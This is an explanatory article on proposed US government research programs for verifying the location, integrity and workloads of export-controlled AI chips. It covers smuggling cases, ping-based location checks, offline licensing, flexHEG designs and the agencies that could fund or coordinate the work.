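# Proposals for government research programs on AI chip verification

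## What AI chip verification is and which agencies could research it

AI chip verification means checking, without relying on the owner's word, which country an AI chip is in, whether anyone has tampered with it, or how much computing it has done. An AI chip here is a data-center processor that companies use to train or run AI models. The debate mainly concerns chips powerful enough to fall under US export controls, such as Nvidia's H100. Chipmakers already sell some of the necessary parts, but others exist only as designs. Since 2023, researchers at American think tanks, and later some members of Congress, have urged the US government to develop the rest.

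Most of that pressure exists because the United States restricts where AI chips may be sent but has little means of finding out where they end up.

### What the export controls do

An export control requires sellers to get a government license before shipping certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles licenses for AI chips. In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses for the most powerful AI chips going to China. It tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and repeated its reasoning that China could use AI models trained on such chips to design better weapons and surveillance systems. Under that version, BIS presumed it would deny applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo and approve most of the rest.

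By the fall of 2026, the license requirement had grown to cover about 40 countries and any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Both law firms note exceptions for certain buyers.

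The 2026 rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which earlier controls on shipments did not cover. Exporters now need a license when they know that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

### How chips reach China anyway

BIS can refuse an export license, but it has little ability to track chips after they are exported. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that neither exporters nor Commerce officials can reliably tell who holds an AI chip once it is abroad. Enforcement relies on the Entity List, a list of blacklisted organizations that exporters check their buyers against. A smuggler can set up a shell company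 online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to expose the company and add it to the list.

In 2024, the news outlet The Information reported that a smuggler had set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data center so that inspectors would find them at the location listed in the paperwork, then shipped them to China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites this reporting and describes the order as H100s worth $120 million, or about $50,000 per chip including its share of the server. The account relies on one outlet's sources, but it is consistent with the export rules of the time. BIS did not yet require a license for an ordinary sale to Malaysia, so a shell company with no visible Chinese parent could buy the chips without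 one.

On-site inspections can also fail, if federal prosecutors are right about a larger case. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three men over servers that a Southeast Asian company had bought for about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the men sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. They also allege that the men filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, and that one of them used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas before a Commerce Department inspection. No court has yet tested these allegations.

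No one knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Using a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases, CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Counts based only on documents are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchase records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low because it includes only chips named in the records.

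In 2025 CNAS put BIS's total budget at $191 million and its enforcement budget at $55 million, compared with an estimated $140 million in smugglers' profits from just three reported cases. CNAS recommended several measures that need no new technology: more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, and a duty to notify BIS when a controlled chip changes hands. It also recommended that chip designers add location verification, partly to catch smugglers and partly to learn how much smuggling there is.

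### The basic terms

A *hardware-enabled mechanism* (HEM) is a feature built into a chip or its server that helps someone verify or enforce a rule about the chip. Some authors call this "on-chip governance." A familiar example is the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a security module that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run on the phone, which helps deter theft and keep out unauthorized apps.

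*Location verification* is any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. The version that CNAS favors times a chip's reply to a server at a known place. It is deliberately imprecise, so officials would learn that a chip cannot be in China but not which building it is in.

*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. It works much like a passport, which an inspector can accept without knowing the traveler because they trust the issuer and passports are hard to forge. CNAS notes that Google already checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many video games use a component called a trusted platform module to keep cheaters out.

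*Workload verification* means producing evidence about what computation a chip has done, such as the size of a training run. An electricity meter similarly records how much power a house used, but not what for. CNAS describes on-chip meters that would measure arithmetic operations, power consumption and data traffic, and considers much of the necessary hardware to be in high-end chips already.

The comparison with consumer devices is limited because most iPhone owners want the Secure Enclave to work, while a smuggler with a rack of H100s wants the chips' protections to fail and has the time, tools and physical access to attack them. Nvidia's H100 already includes a protected area that shields data during processing, but CNAS judges that it cannot withstand an attacker with physical access. Much of the case for publicly funded research is based on this weakness.

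Another reason for suspicion is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s. It had a back door that let government officials read private data. CNAS treats it as the model of what to avoid, and argues that a good mechanism needs no back door or secret monitoring.

### Two purposes

Proposals for chip verification have two different purposes in mind, and they do not need the same technology.

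One purpose of AI chip verification is to enforce export controls now. This usually means finding out where a chip is when a smuggler or dishonest reseller may be hiding its location. Even a rough location helps. If a location check can no longer confirm that a chip registered to a Malaysian company is outside China, BIS knows which sale to investigate.

The other is to check compliance with rules on AI development. CNAS had in mind the reporting duties for large training runs in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, and international agreements that governments have yet to make. A government that agreed to limit the size of training runs would want proof that its rivals were complying, but no developer would want to hand over code or data to provide it. Checking compliance would therefore require workload verification through a mechanism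 that both sides trust. This is technically much harder, and few legal duties currently depend on it.

The rule of November 2026 brings the two closer together. A chip that sits lawfully in Thailand and serves a Chinese customer over the internet would pass any location check. To learn whether the data center has crossed the new threshold, BIS relies on exporters to obtain and keep records of how the data center screens its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These records are again documents, which the shell companies were good at producing. Chips that could report how they are used and for whom would give BIS better evidence, but no one sells them yet.

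### Programs, standards and requirements

Three federal agencies come up again and again in the proposals, and they do quite different work.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Defense Department, funds high-risk, time-limited research projects. CNAS suggested that it take on verification technology at the earliest stage, and singled out its System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware project as particularly relevant.

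The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and publishes technical standards but does not regulate companies. One of its standards, FIPS 140-3, defines four increasing levels of security, including resistance to physical attack, for processors that protect secrets.

BIS writes the export rules, decides on license applications and investigates violations. It can require a feature in exported chips or reward sellers who include it, but it does not usually pay for research.

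The agencies also have different tools. A *research program* funds work to find out whether something can be built and whether it withstands attack. It binds nobody and may fail. A *technical standard* specifies what a product must do to be called secure at a given level, and how to test it. Companies can ignore a standard until a customer or regulator requires it. A *legal requirement* is a statute or regulation backed by penalties.

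Location verification could go through research, standard-setting and regulation. DARPA might pay one team to build it and another to try to break it. NIST might then publish the accuracy and tamper resistance that a product must reach. Congress or BIS might ban exports of chips without it, as the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would do. CNAS proposed an intermediate step in which BIS, for some destinations, would presume approval for chips with secure location verification and presume denial for chips without it. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build the feature without requiring them to.

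Supporters of chip verification often disagree about how much research should come before requirements. CNAS thought that country-level location verification was ready to implement in 2024, but wanted more research before anyone relied on mechanisms with higher stakes, such as a design that makes a chip slow down or stop without a current license. It warned that requiring a technology before it has passed serious tests could force a choice between security and usability. Waiting also has a drawback, because chips that leave the factory without the necessary hardware may stay in use for years.

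### The request of October 2023

BIS took an early official step on the subject in the October 2023 rule that tightened the chip controls. In one of seven questions for public comment, it asked about "technical solutions" that would keep controlled chips "from being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". BIS said that such chips could then be exempted from the export classifications that trigger a license requirement.

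Officials gave the example of a product containing up to 256 AI chips that exchange data freely, with the set's connection to anything outside it limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Training a very large model requires many chips that constantly share results, so the slow connection would make it impractical to join several sets together. Small and medium training runs could go on as before. To stop buyers from rewiring the machine, each chip might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in a tamperproof part of the silicon. BIS wanted specific proposals that "would be difficult to circumvent", with estimates of how long they would take to bring to market, what they would cost, and whether customers would buy the products.

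That example would limit what a chip can do but would not show BIS where the chip is. The question does not mention location verification, which later dominated the debate in Congress. BIS also offered no money, so companies would pay for development in the hope of an exemption whose terms BIS had not yet written.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later moved the deadline for comments from December 18 to January 17, 2024, and think tanks and advocates responded. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the question and introduced its own on-chip governance project in its reply. In January 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, used the question's heading as the subtitle of a working paper. In December 2024, more than a year after the request, CNAS was still urging the Commerce Department to define which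 features would exempt a chip from new restrictions.

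## Deciding what a research program should build

Some verification technologies need little public research. High-end AI chips can already sign messages, so timing a chip's reply to a distant server mostly takes software and a network of servers. More ambitious proposals, such as chips that stop working without a license, need much more research. They depend on protecting a chip's secrets from a wealthy owner who is free to take it apart, and that remains an open problem. A program could finish the modest technologies, attempt the ambitious ones, or try to do both.

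### How a ping locates a chip

Ping-based location verification starts with a *landmark*, a server whose location the verifier knows. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare a reply in advance.

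The timing limits how far away the chip can be. Signals cover about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the exchange takes *T* milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that time traveling in each direction, so:

distance ≤ 200 km × *T* ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

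Suppose a reseller says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply would put the chip within about 1,000 km of Singapore, which rules out China, since even Hainan in the far south is nearly 2,000 km away. A 30-millisecond reply would not rule out China, because Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong are both within 3,000 km of Singapore. Officials could then try again or use a landmark nearer the claimed address. Using several landmarks also helps, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

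The method is weakest near borders. A chip that replies to a landmark in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could be up to 200 km away, and the Chinese border is closer than that.

Satellite positioning would be far more precise than timing, but it is easier to fake. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 meters, while timing narrows a chip's position to between 10 and 1,000 km. But someone can forge GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and here the likely forger is the person who has the chip. GPS signals also often fail to get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes. IAPS also considered having the chip report which cell towers or wifi routers it can detect, and found this insecure for similar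 reasons.

IAPS warned that moderately or highly capable adversaries could still manipulate the timing results. The risk depends partly on how precise an estimate officials want. The distance limit above relies only on the speed of light in fiber. Officials could get a tighter estimate by assuming typical network delays, but that estimate would be wrong for a chip with an unusually fast connection.

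### What it would cost and how soon it could work

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In the Malaysian smuggling case, 20 H100s cost about $1 million, including their share of the servers.

The estimate is for a system that only has to confirm that a chip is outside the restricted countries, and it assumes that chips need no new hardware. IAPS treated finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world as a separate, harder problem, with several parts still unsolved. It also recommended a central registry of chips and their owners, which would be another system to build and run. Even for the narrower task, IAPS called placing the landmarks a non-trivial problem. It used real ping data from Japan and China to illustrate how regulators could test an owner's claim.

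Estimates differ on how long ping-based checks would take to put in place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says the government could do it in about a year, because the checks use attestation features that chips already have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as high but allows two to four years. Recent events favor the shorter estimate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration on Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia has built its own version, according to a Reuters report that PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* summarizes.

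A working demonstration leaves some practical problems unsolved. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip that is switched off cannot reply. A missing reply would be informative only if the owner had to bring the chip online by a certain date. IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, but a power failure or a routine move would look the same remotely, so someone has to find out what happened.

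### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assesses how much location verification would add to enforcement. It concludes that the method would help by producing leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive, but that it also has significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention.

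CSET judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Repeatability matters because, in the Malaysian case, the smuggler's chips stayed in the right data center until after the inspection. If prosecutors are right, the hair dryer and replica servers in the 2026 indictment show why security matters too.

Only two methods met all four criteria. The table sets CSET's verdicts beside the effectiveness ratings that Avellar and Grunewald gave to similar methods.

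| Method | How it works | Meets all of CSET's criteria | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based checks | Servers time a chip's signed replies | Yes | High |
| Physical inspections | Inspectors visit and check serial numbers | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspections | Owners send selected chips back | No | High, for short-notice requests |
| Video inspections | Inspectors view the data center remotely | No | Medium |
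| Inventory management tools | Software tracks which chips an owner has | No | Not rated |
| GPS | Satellites locate the chip | No | Not rated |
| Network topology | The chip's network connections suggest where it is | No | Not rated |

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET mainly over asking owners to send chips back. Avellar and Grunewald rate the idea highly if the request comes at short notice, presumably because a smuggler would struggle to retrieve a particular chip from China in time. CSET considers it insufficiently secure, as it does every method except pings and physical inspections. They agree more closely about video. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could stage it or replace it with AI-generated footage.

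CSET concluded that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". To compare the two methods that passed, physical inspections and pings, it simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is plausible, because each inspection needs people on site, while a server can check many chips once it is running. CSET expects the advantage of pings to grow as companies install more chips.

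The simulation is good evidence about which method to choose, because the result held across many assumptions. It is weaker evidence about whether to adopt either one. Feldgoise said that the added costs would deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The benefit also depends on the scale of smuggling, which is uncertain. The interview cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 combined.

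Critics also doubt that tracking would work on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that chips sit inside devices, which sit inside servers, often in opaque facilities with several layers of ownership and equipment. Pings partly answer this objection because the chip itself signs the reply, whatever device or server it is in. But knowing that a chip is in Singapore does not tell officials who is using it.

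CSET recommended that regulators begin by letting each responsible company choose its own method. Feldgoise added that BIS should accept any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means pings, physical inspections or something new. After a testing period, BIS could either require the methods that had worked best or keep letting companies choose.

CSET is less flexible about responsibility. It wants one body, whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to know where each chip should be and report any that is elsewhere, even after the chip has changed hands several times. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip designer that ran them would have a conflict of interest in checking its own customers.

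Some in the chip industry also doubt that one method will suit every case. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a system in which chips regularly check that their neighbors are still there. It would not show where the chips are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid notice. The article also notes that buyers and regulators need different levels of precision, and that greater certainty uses more power, reduces performance and costs more money.

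If BIS follows CSET's advice, companies will do much of the early development on location verification. Public money would then be most useful for independent testing. A company that chooses its own method has little reason to publicize the method's failures, and BIS could not compare products if each company tested its own in a different way.

### What is not ready

Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the private key it uses to sign replies, which would make any location check that relied on the key worthless. To reduce this risk, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a chip by measurable quirks of its hardware. In small-scale tests in 2026, the method recognized chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy. A regulator would need it to work for hundreds of thousands of chips, keep working as they age, and withstand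 attempts to imitate the quirks, none of which small tests can show.

The protection a chip needs depends on what officials want the protection to achieve. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), evidence of tampering is enough if the aim is only to verify what chips have done. A sealed enclosure does not have to keep everyone out, as long as nobody can open many of them without being noticed. A mechanism that controls what a chip does in future needs much stronger protection. By the time an inspector finds a broken seal, the owner may have used the chip for months, so the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker gets past the protections.

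Current chips may not meet even the lower standard. CNAS judged that the H100's protected area could not withstand physical attack, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the chip's protection against reinstalling old firmware probably too weak, so a secure version might need new chips. The problem is harder if a government backs the owner. Drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that chips would need to resist well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, and lists this among the open challenges.

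In the usual design for offline licensing, an issuer signs a license that lets one chip work for a limited time or do a limited amount of computing. The chip checks the signature and then runs normally. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner installs a new license. The method is called offline because the chip does not need a constant internet connection.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, proposed offline licensing as one of two ways to make chips safe enough to exempt from export controls. Offline licensing has an advantage over pings, because the license expires even if a smuggler keeps the chip disconnected.

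Offline licensing also creates larger risks. An owner who has lost the use of expensive chips has a strong reason to attack the licensing mechanism, which therefore needs the more demanding kind of tamper protection. If the issuer makes a mistake or stops operating, honest customers lose the use of their chips too. Foreign buyers may also worry that the issuer's government could use licenses as leverage in an unrelated dispute. O'Gara and colleagues present offline licensing as an option if the risks of AI come to justify it, or for less trusted buyers.

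RAND's other proposal, the *fixed set*, would limit how chips can be linked. It follows the same principle as the 256-chip example that BIS gave in October 2023.

O'Gara and colleagues say the largest models are trained on clusters of more than 100,000 H100s, about 400 times as many as in BIS's example. They suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could make it possible to verify which chips are working together and to limit their number if a regulation required it. Encryption could also protect models and data from theft, which would benefit honest customers.

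O'Gara and colleagues note that chip designs and network layouts vary widely, and that any mechanism has to fit many of them. A limit that works for one manufacturer's chips today may be awkward or useless on the next generation. It would also do nothing about customers who don't need to link large numbers of chips, such as those who only want to run models that others have already trained.

The simplest form of workload verification would count how much computing a chip has done. Under President Biden's 2023 order, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them running at full speed would reach the threshold in about 12 days, but each chip would have done only about 10²¹ operations. An auditor would therefore need to know how the chips were linked, identify which ones had worked on the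 same model, and add up their counts.

Verifying what the chips did is harder. A regulator might want to know what data a developer used, or whether a model passed a safety test, without seeing the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that flows into and out of a cluster, which would help an auditor check the developer's account of its work. But the proposal leaves others to decide which work the rules allow. It also does not address undeclared chips, so a developer could present perfect records for one data center and do forbidden work in another.

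Some of the necessary technology already exists. Many processors, like the H100, have a protected area for data called a *trusted execution environment*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers this approach viable for smaller models, but not yet for the largest, which run across many chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would need no new hardware. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

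### A design meant to cover everything

Researchers have also proposed a single system, called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG), that could support most of these mechanisms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller *guarantee processor*. This processor monitors the AI chip, signs statements about what the chip has done, and can optionally enforce rules. Several AI chips could also share one enclosure.

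If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs the statements. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it. The designers keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. That would reassure a foreign buyer who fears a kill switch, but the buyer would still need a way to confirm that the chip follows the published design.

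An IFP essay proposes the idea as a target for a publicly backed program, with a suggested budget of about $30 million. Its author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so the essay is not an independent endorsement. IFP wants hardware that can prove claims about AI development, keep sensitive data private, resist sophisticated attacks, allow outsiders to inspect its design, support many kinds of rules, and accept secure updates after delivery.

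The IFP design has four main components:

- The guarantee processor encrypts and authenticates data from the AI chip and produces evidence about its use.
- The enclosure detects interference, wipes secrets and disables the chip.
- An update system fixes security flaws in the guarantee processor's firmware and can change the rules that it enforces.
- An interlock connects the guarantee processor to the path that data takes to and from the AI chip.

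The interlock matters because the guarantee processor can only attest to data it can access. If the chip could exchange data by another route, the processor's signed statements would be accurate but incomplete. The interlock prevents this, so an auditor does not have to trust the rest of the machine.

Several of these goals conflict. An update system lets the manufacturer repair flaws, but whoever controls it can also change the rules after a customer has bought the chip. Two rival governments would have to agree on who may sign updates, a political question that engineers cannot settle on their own. An open design helps buyers trust the hardware, and IFP argues that it also makes the hardware more secure because more people can look for flaws. But it cannot show that the chip a buyer receives matches the published design.

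IFP's target for a public program is a prototype at Technology Readiness Level 5 to 6, not a finished product. The scale runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (proven in use), and levels 5 to 6 require showing that the prototype works in a relevant environment. Chip designers and data center companies would then develop it further and work out the effects on performance, energy use and maintenance.

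Such a prototype would be a large step forward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes flexHEG as conceptual. Most of flexHEG's parts resemble things engineers already build, but it is unclear whether they can be combined in a data center chip at an acceptable cost and still withstand a determined attacker.

### A narrow program or a broad one

The case for a narrow program on location verification is that BIS already has export rules to enforce, the basic method works on current chips, and the government would lose little money if the program failed. The program could test the method against smugglers' likely behavior, work out where to put landmarks, and give BIS something usable within a year or two.

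A narrow program might spend public money on work industry is already doing. It would also do nothing about chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which the November 2026 rule made a concern for BIS.

IFP's argument for a broad program starts with the market. Model developers, data center owners and their customers would all benefit from being able to prove what their systems do. IFP argues that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to build the technology for this, and that without public support it will arrive too late for the data centers that companies will build over the next few years. It compares AI today to the used-car trade before odometers, when sellers knew far more than buyers about a car's condition. But people have long rolled back odometers, and a chip in the hands of a hostile state is much harder to protect from tampering.

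Long lead times are another argument for starting early. O'Gara and colleagues expect changes to AI hardware to take a long time to reach production, so they want governments to fund research before a mechanism is needed. This would create options that governments may later decide not to use. The argument is reasonable for research that costs tens of millions of dollars, but weaker for putting the resulting hardware into every chip, which would impose costs on customers for rules that may never exist.

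The two programs also overlap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to a working flexHEG would probably take less than a year. A strong version of flexHEG might make those checks unnecessary, since regulators could control a chip's use wherever it was. But if flexHEG failed, a program that had postponed work on location would have nothing to give BIS. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly favors developing offline licensing and fixed sets alongside flexHEG, because they could reduce risks sooner and lay the groundwork for flexHEG.

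Secure keys and reliable evidence of tampering are the best place to begin, because both programs need them. Location checks depend on a key that the owner cannot copy, and so does every statement a guarantee processor signs. A program could test these protections in a location system, where a failure would mean BIS missed some leads, before anyone relied on them to decide whether a customer's chips may run.

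## Choosing who runs the program

Developing secure keys and reliable evidence of tampering requires engineers to build them, other engineers to try to break them, and chipmakers willing to use the results in their products. No single US agency can supply all three. For example, DARPA has the research money, while BIS has the influence over chipmakers.

Most proposals ask one body to coordinate research done by several others. The most detailed plans date from 2024, and the Trump administration has since shut down one of the organizations they relied on.

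### A group created by the White House

*A National Secure Electronics Initiative* (Breckenfeld, 2020) urged the next president to start a program, led by the White House, to make hardware as measurably secure as strong encryption makes data. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that develops science policy, published the plan before the export controls on AI chips. The program would expand the Defense Department's existing work on trustworthy chips to cover companies and city governments, pay for early research, and work with industry and universities to agree on ways to measure security.

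Breckenfeld was worried about foreign adversaries tampering with chips that Americans depend on. The aim was to protect a chip's owner from outsiders, whereas AI chip verification has to work even when the owner is the attacker. Much of the engineering is the same, but customers have less reason to pay for protection against the chip's owner.

Breckenfeld also wanted the program to complement the chip manufacturing bills then before Congress without depending on them. Later proposals relied heavily on organizations that the resulting law created, and this turned out to be a weakness.

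CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) recommended an executive order creating an interagency working group, led by NIST, to get on-chip governance mechanisms built into every data-center AI chip under export controls. Staff would come from the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies. A panel of industry and university experts would advise on standards and research. CNAS argued that the work needed a long collaboration between government and industry, and that an executive order could speed it up.

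NIST is a sensible choice to lead an interagency group. It already writes security standards for hardware, and companies can speak more openly to an agency that cannot fine them. But NIST does not control the Pentagon's research budget or BIS's licensing decisions, so the group would work only while the White House kept pressing the other agencies to take part.

The goal that CNAS gave the group, to put mechanisms in every controlled chip, is more debatable. It commits the group to success before the research is done, when a research program needs to be free to conclude that a mechanism does not work. CNAS itself said that existing technology needed hardening before anyone could rely on it against a determined attacker.

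Neither President Biden nor President Trump appears to have created the group. An order creating it might not have lasted anyway, since Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. CNAS had described helping developers comply with that order as one use for on-chip mechanisms.

### Leaving the work to chip companies

CNAS thought that the companies designing commercial chips, rather than the government, would have to do the large majority of the research, since the mechanisms have to go into those chips. Its December 2024 working paper named Nvidia, Intel and AMD as uniquely well placed to do it, because they have the engineers and control the core technology.

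CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments" to give chip designers a reason to build security features. The idea borrows from vaccine policy, where governments sign contracts that guarantee a market for a vaccine before anyone has developed it. The Commerce Department would promise designers access to foreign customers if they built a specified set of features. For example, it might promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or to stop presuming that it will deny export licenses for lower-risk customers in China. Commerce would decide which features each destination required by studying what attackers there could do, with help from the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security.

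The approach costs the Treasury nothing, and the incentive could be large because export controls have cost chipmakers a lot of revenue. CNAS also urged companies to start early, because having the features ready would give them a head start in controlled markets.

Companies might not believe the promise. A vaccine contract binds the government that signs it, but a promise about export controls is harder to make binding because a government will want to be able to tighten the controls if a threat grows. A chipmaker could spend years on a security feature and then lose the market anyway. The November 2026 rule, which extended license requirements to several more countries, shows that this risk is real.

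The government has since shown that it will bargain over access to China. In August 2025 the White House made a deal with Nvidia and AMD to collect 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales there, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025), an article from the American Institute of Physics. CNAS would have asked for security features instead. A share of revenue is easier to obtain and needs no research, but it gives BIS no information about where the chips go.

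Companies are also poor judges of their own products. Nvidia has already built a way to check the location of its chips, but an outside body would need to test whether a smuggler could defeat it. The case for a public agency is clearest for this kind of testing.

### How CNAS divided the public share

In January 2024 CNAS suggested that researchers outside the chip companies develop technologies that the whole industry could share. For example, university and commercial hardware security labs could develop a tamper-proof enclosure. NIST would arrange funding with DARPA and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium that supports university research. NIST would also publish standards and reference implementations, which are working examples that companies can copy.

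The December paper went further and matched tasks to particular organizations, including the Microelectronics Commons and the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC). The Microelectronics Commons is a Defense Department network that helps turn laboratory designs into chips that a factory can make. The NSTC is a research consortium of government and industry that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the Commerce Department to set up. A nonprofit called Natcast ran the NSTC when CNAS was writing.

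| Organization | Task that CNAS proposed | Why it could suit the task |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Early, high-risk research | Has run projects on secure hardware |
| Microelectronics Commons | First prototypes | Works on the step from laboratory to factory |
| NSTC, through Natcast | A "grand challenge," and support for prototypes until industry takes over | Brings chipmakers and agencies together |
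| National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program | Tamper-proof casings | Works on how manufacturers enclose and connect chips |
| NIST | Security standards and coordination among funders | Already publishes hardware security standards |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Bug bounties and red-teaming | Finds and helps fix security flaws |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), in Britain | Joint research and searches for vulnerabilities | Funds high-risk research, as DARPA does |

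CNAS described a process in which the NSTC would take up technologies from the Commons and support them until they were reliable enough for private industry. This process involves many handovers, and each depends on the next organization having the money and interest to continue. The December paper also did not repeat the call for an executive order. It recommended that the NSTC coordinate the chipmakers, the Commons and NIST, and that NIST coordinate the funders, which made it less clear who would be in charge.

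CISA's tasks are the easiest to separate from the rest. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws, and red-teaming means having experts attack a product before real attackers do. In January 2024, CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of AI chips already on sale. Such a prize needs no new hardware and would quickly show whether the signing keys in current chips are secure enough for location checks.

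CNAS linked these tests to export licensing. Chips would go first to less hostile settings, and officials would rely on their mechanisms in riskier places only as the mechanisms survived more attacks. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so BIS would have to agree to use its results. CISA would also probably need to hire a specialist laboratory, because it usually works on software and networks, and the most worrying attacks on an AI chip involve opening it up.

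CNAS wanted NIST to build on existing industry standards by collecting them and identifying what they lacked for verification, which is ordinary work for NIST. One source of these standards is the Open Compute Project, a consortium that includes nearly every large chip and computing company. It runs a program to standardize security reviews of data center equipment and maintains Caliptra, an open specification for security features inside a chip.

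### What DARPA has funded instead

Besides DARPA's hardware security project, CNAS pointed to a DARPA project on new ways of manufacturing chips, and suggested that the agency start projects specifically on hardware-enabled mechanisms. A new project would probably be necessary because the existing security project aimed at attacks that come through software, while a smuggler who has the chip can attack the hardware directly.

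DARPA's way of working suits the problem because its program managers run projects for a few years, often with several teams trying different designs, and can end the ones that fail. But DARPA mainly serves the military, which does not need to export AI chips or inspect them abroad. A defense agency's involvement could also make foreign buyers suspicious. A customer in Malaysia, for example, may not see much difference between DARPA and the National Security Agency, which developed the Clipper chip.

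In June 2026 DARPA began a large program on AI security that does not cover chip verification. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes research projects that universities will lead, with access to computing power and models from AI companies. DARPA runs the program with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works with AI developers on testing models. The program was a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan.

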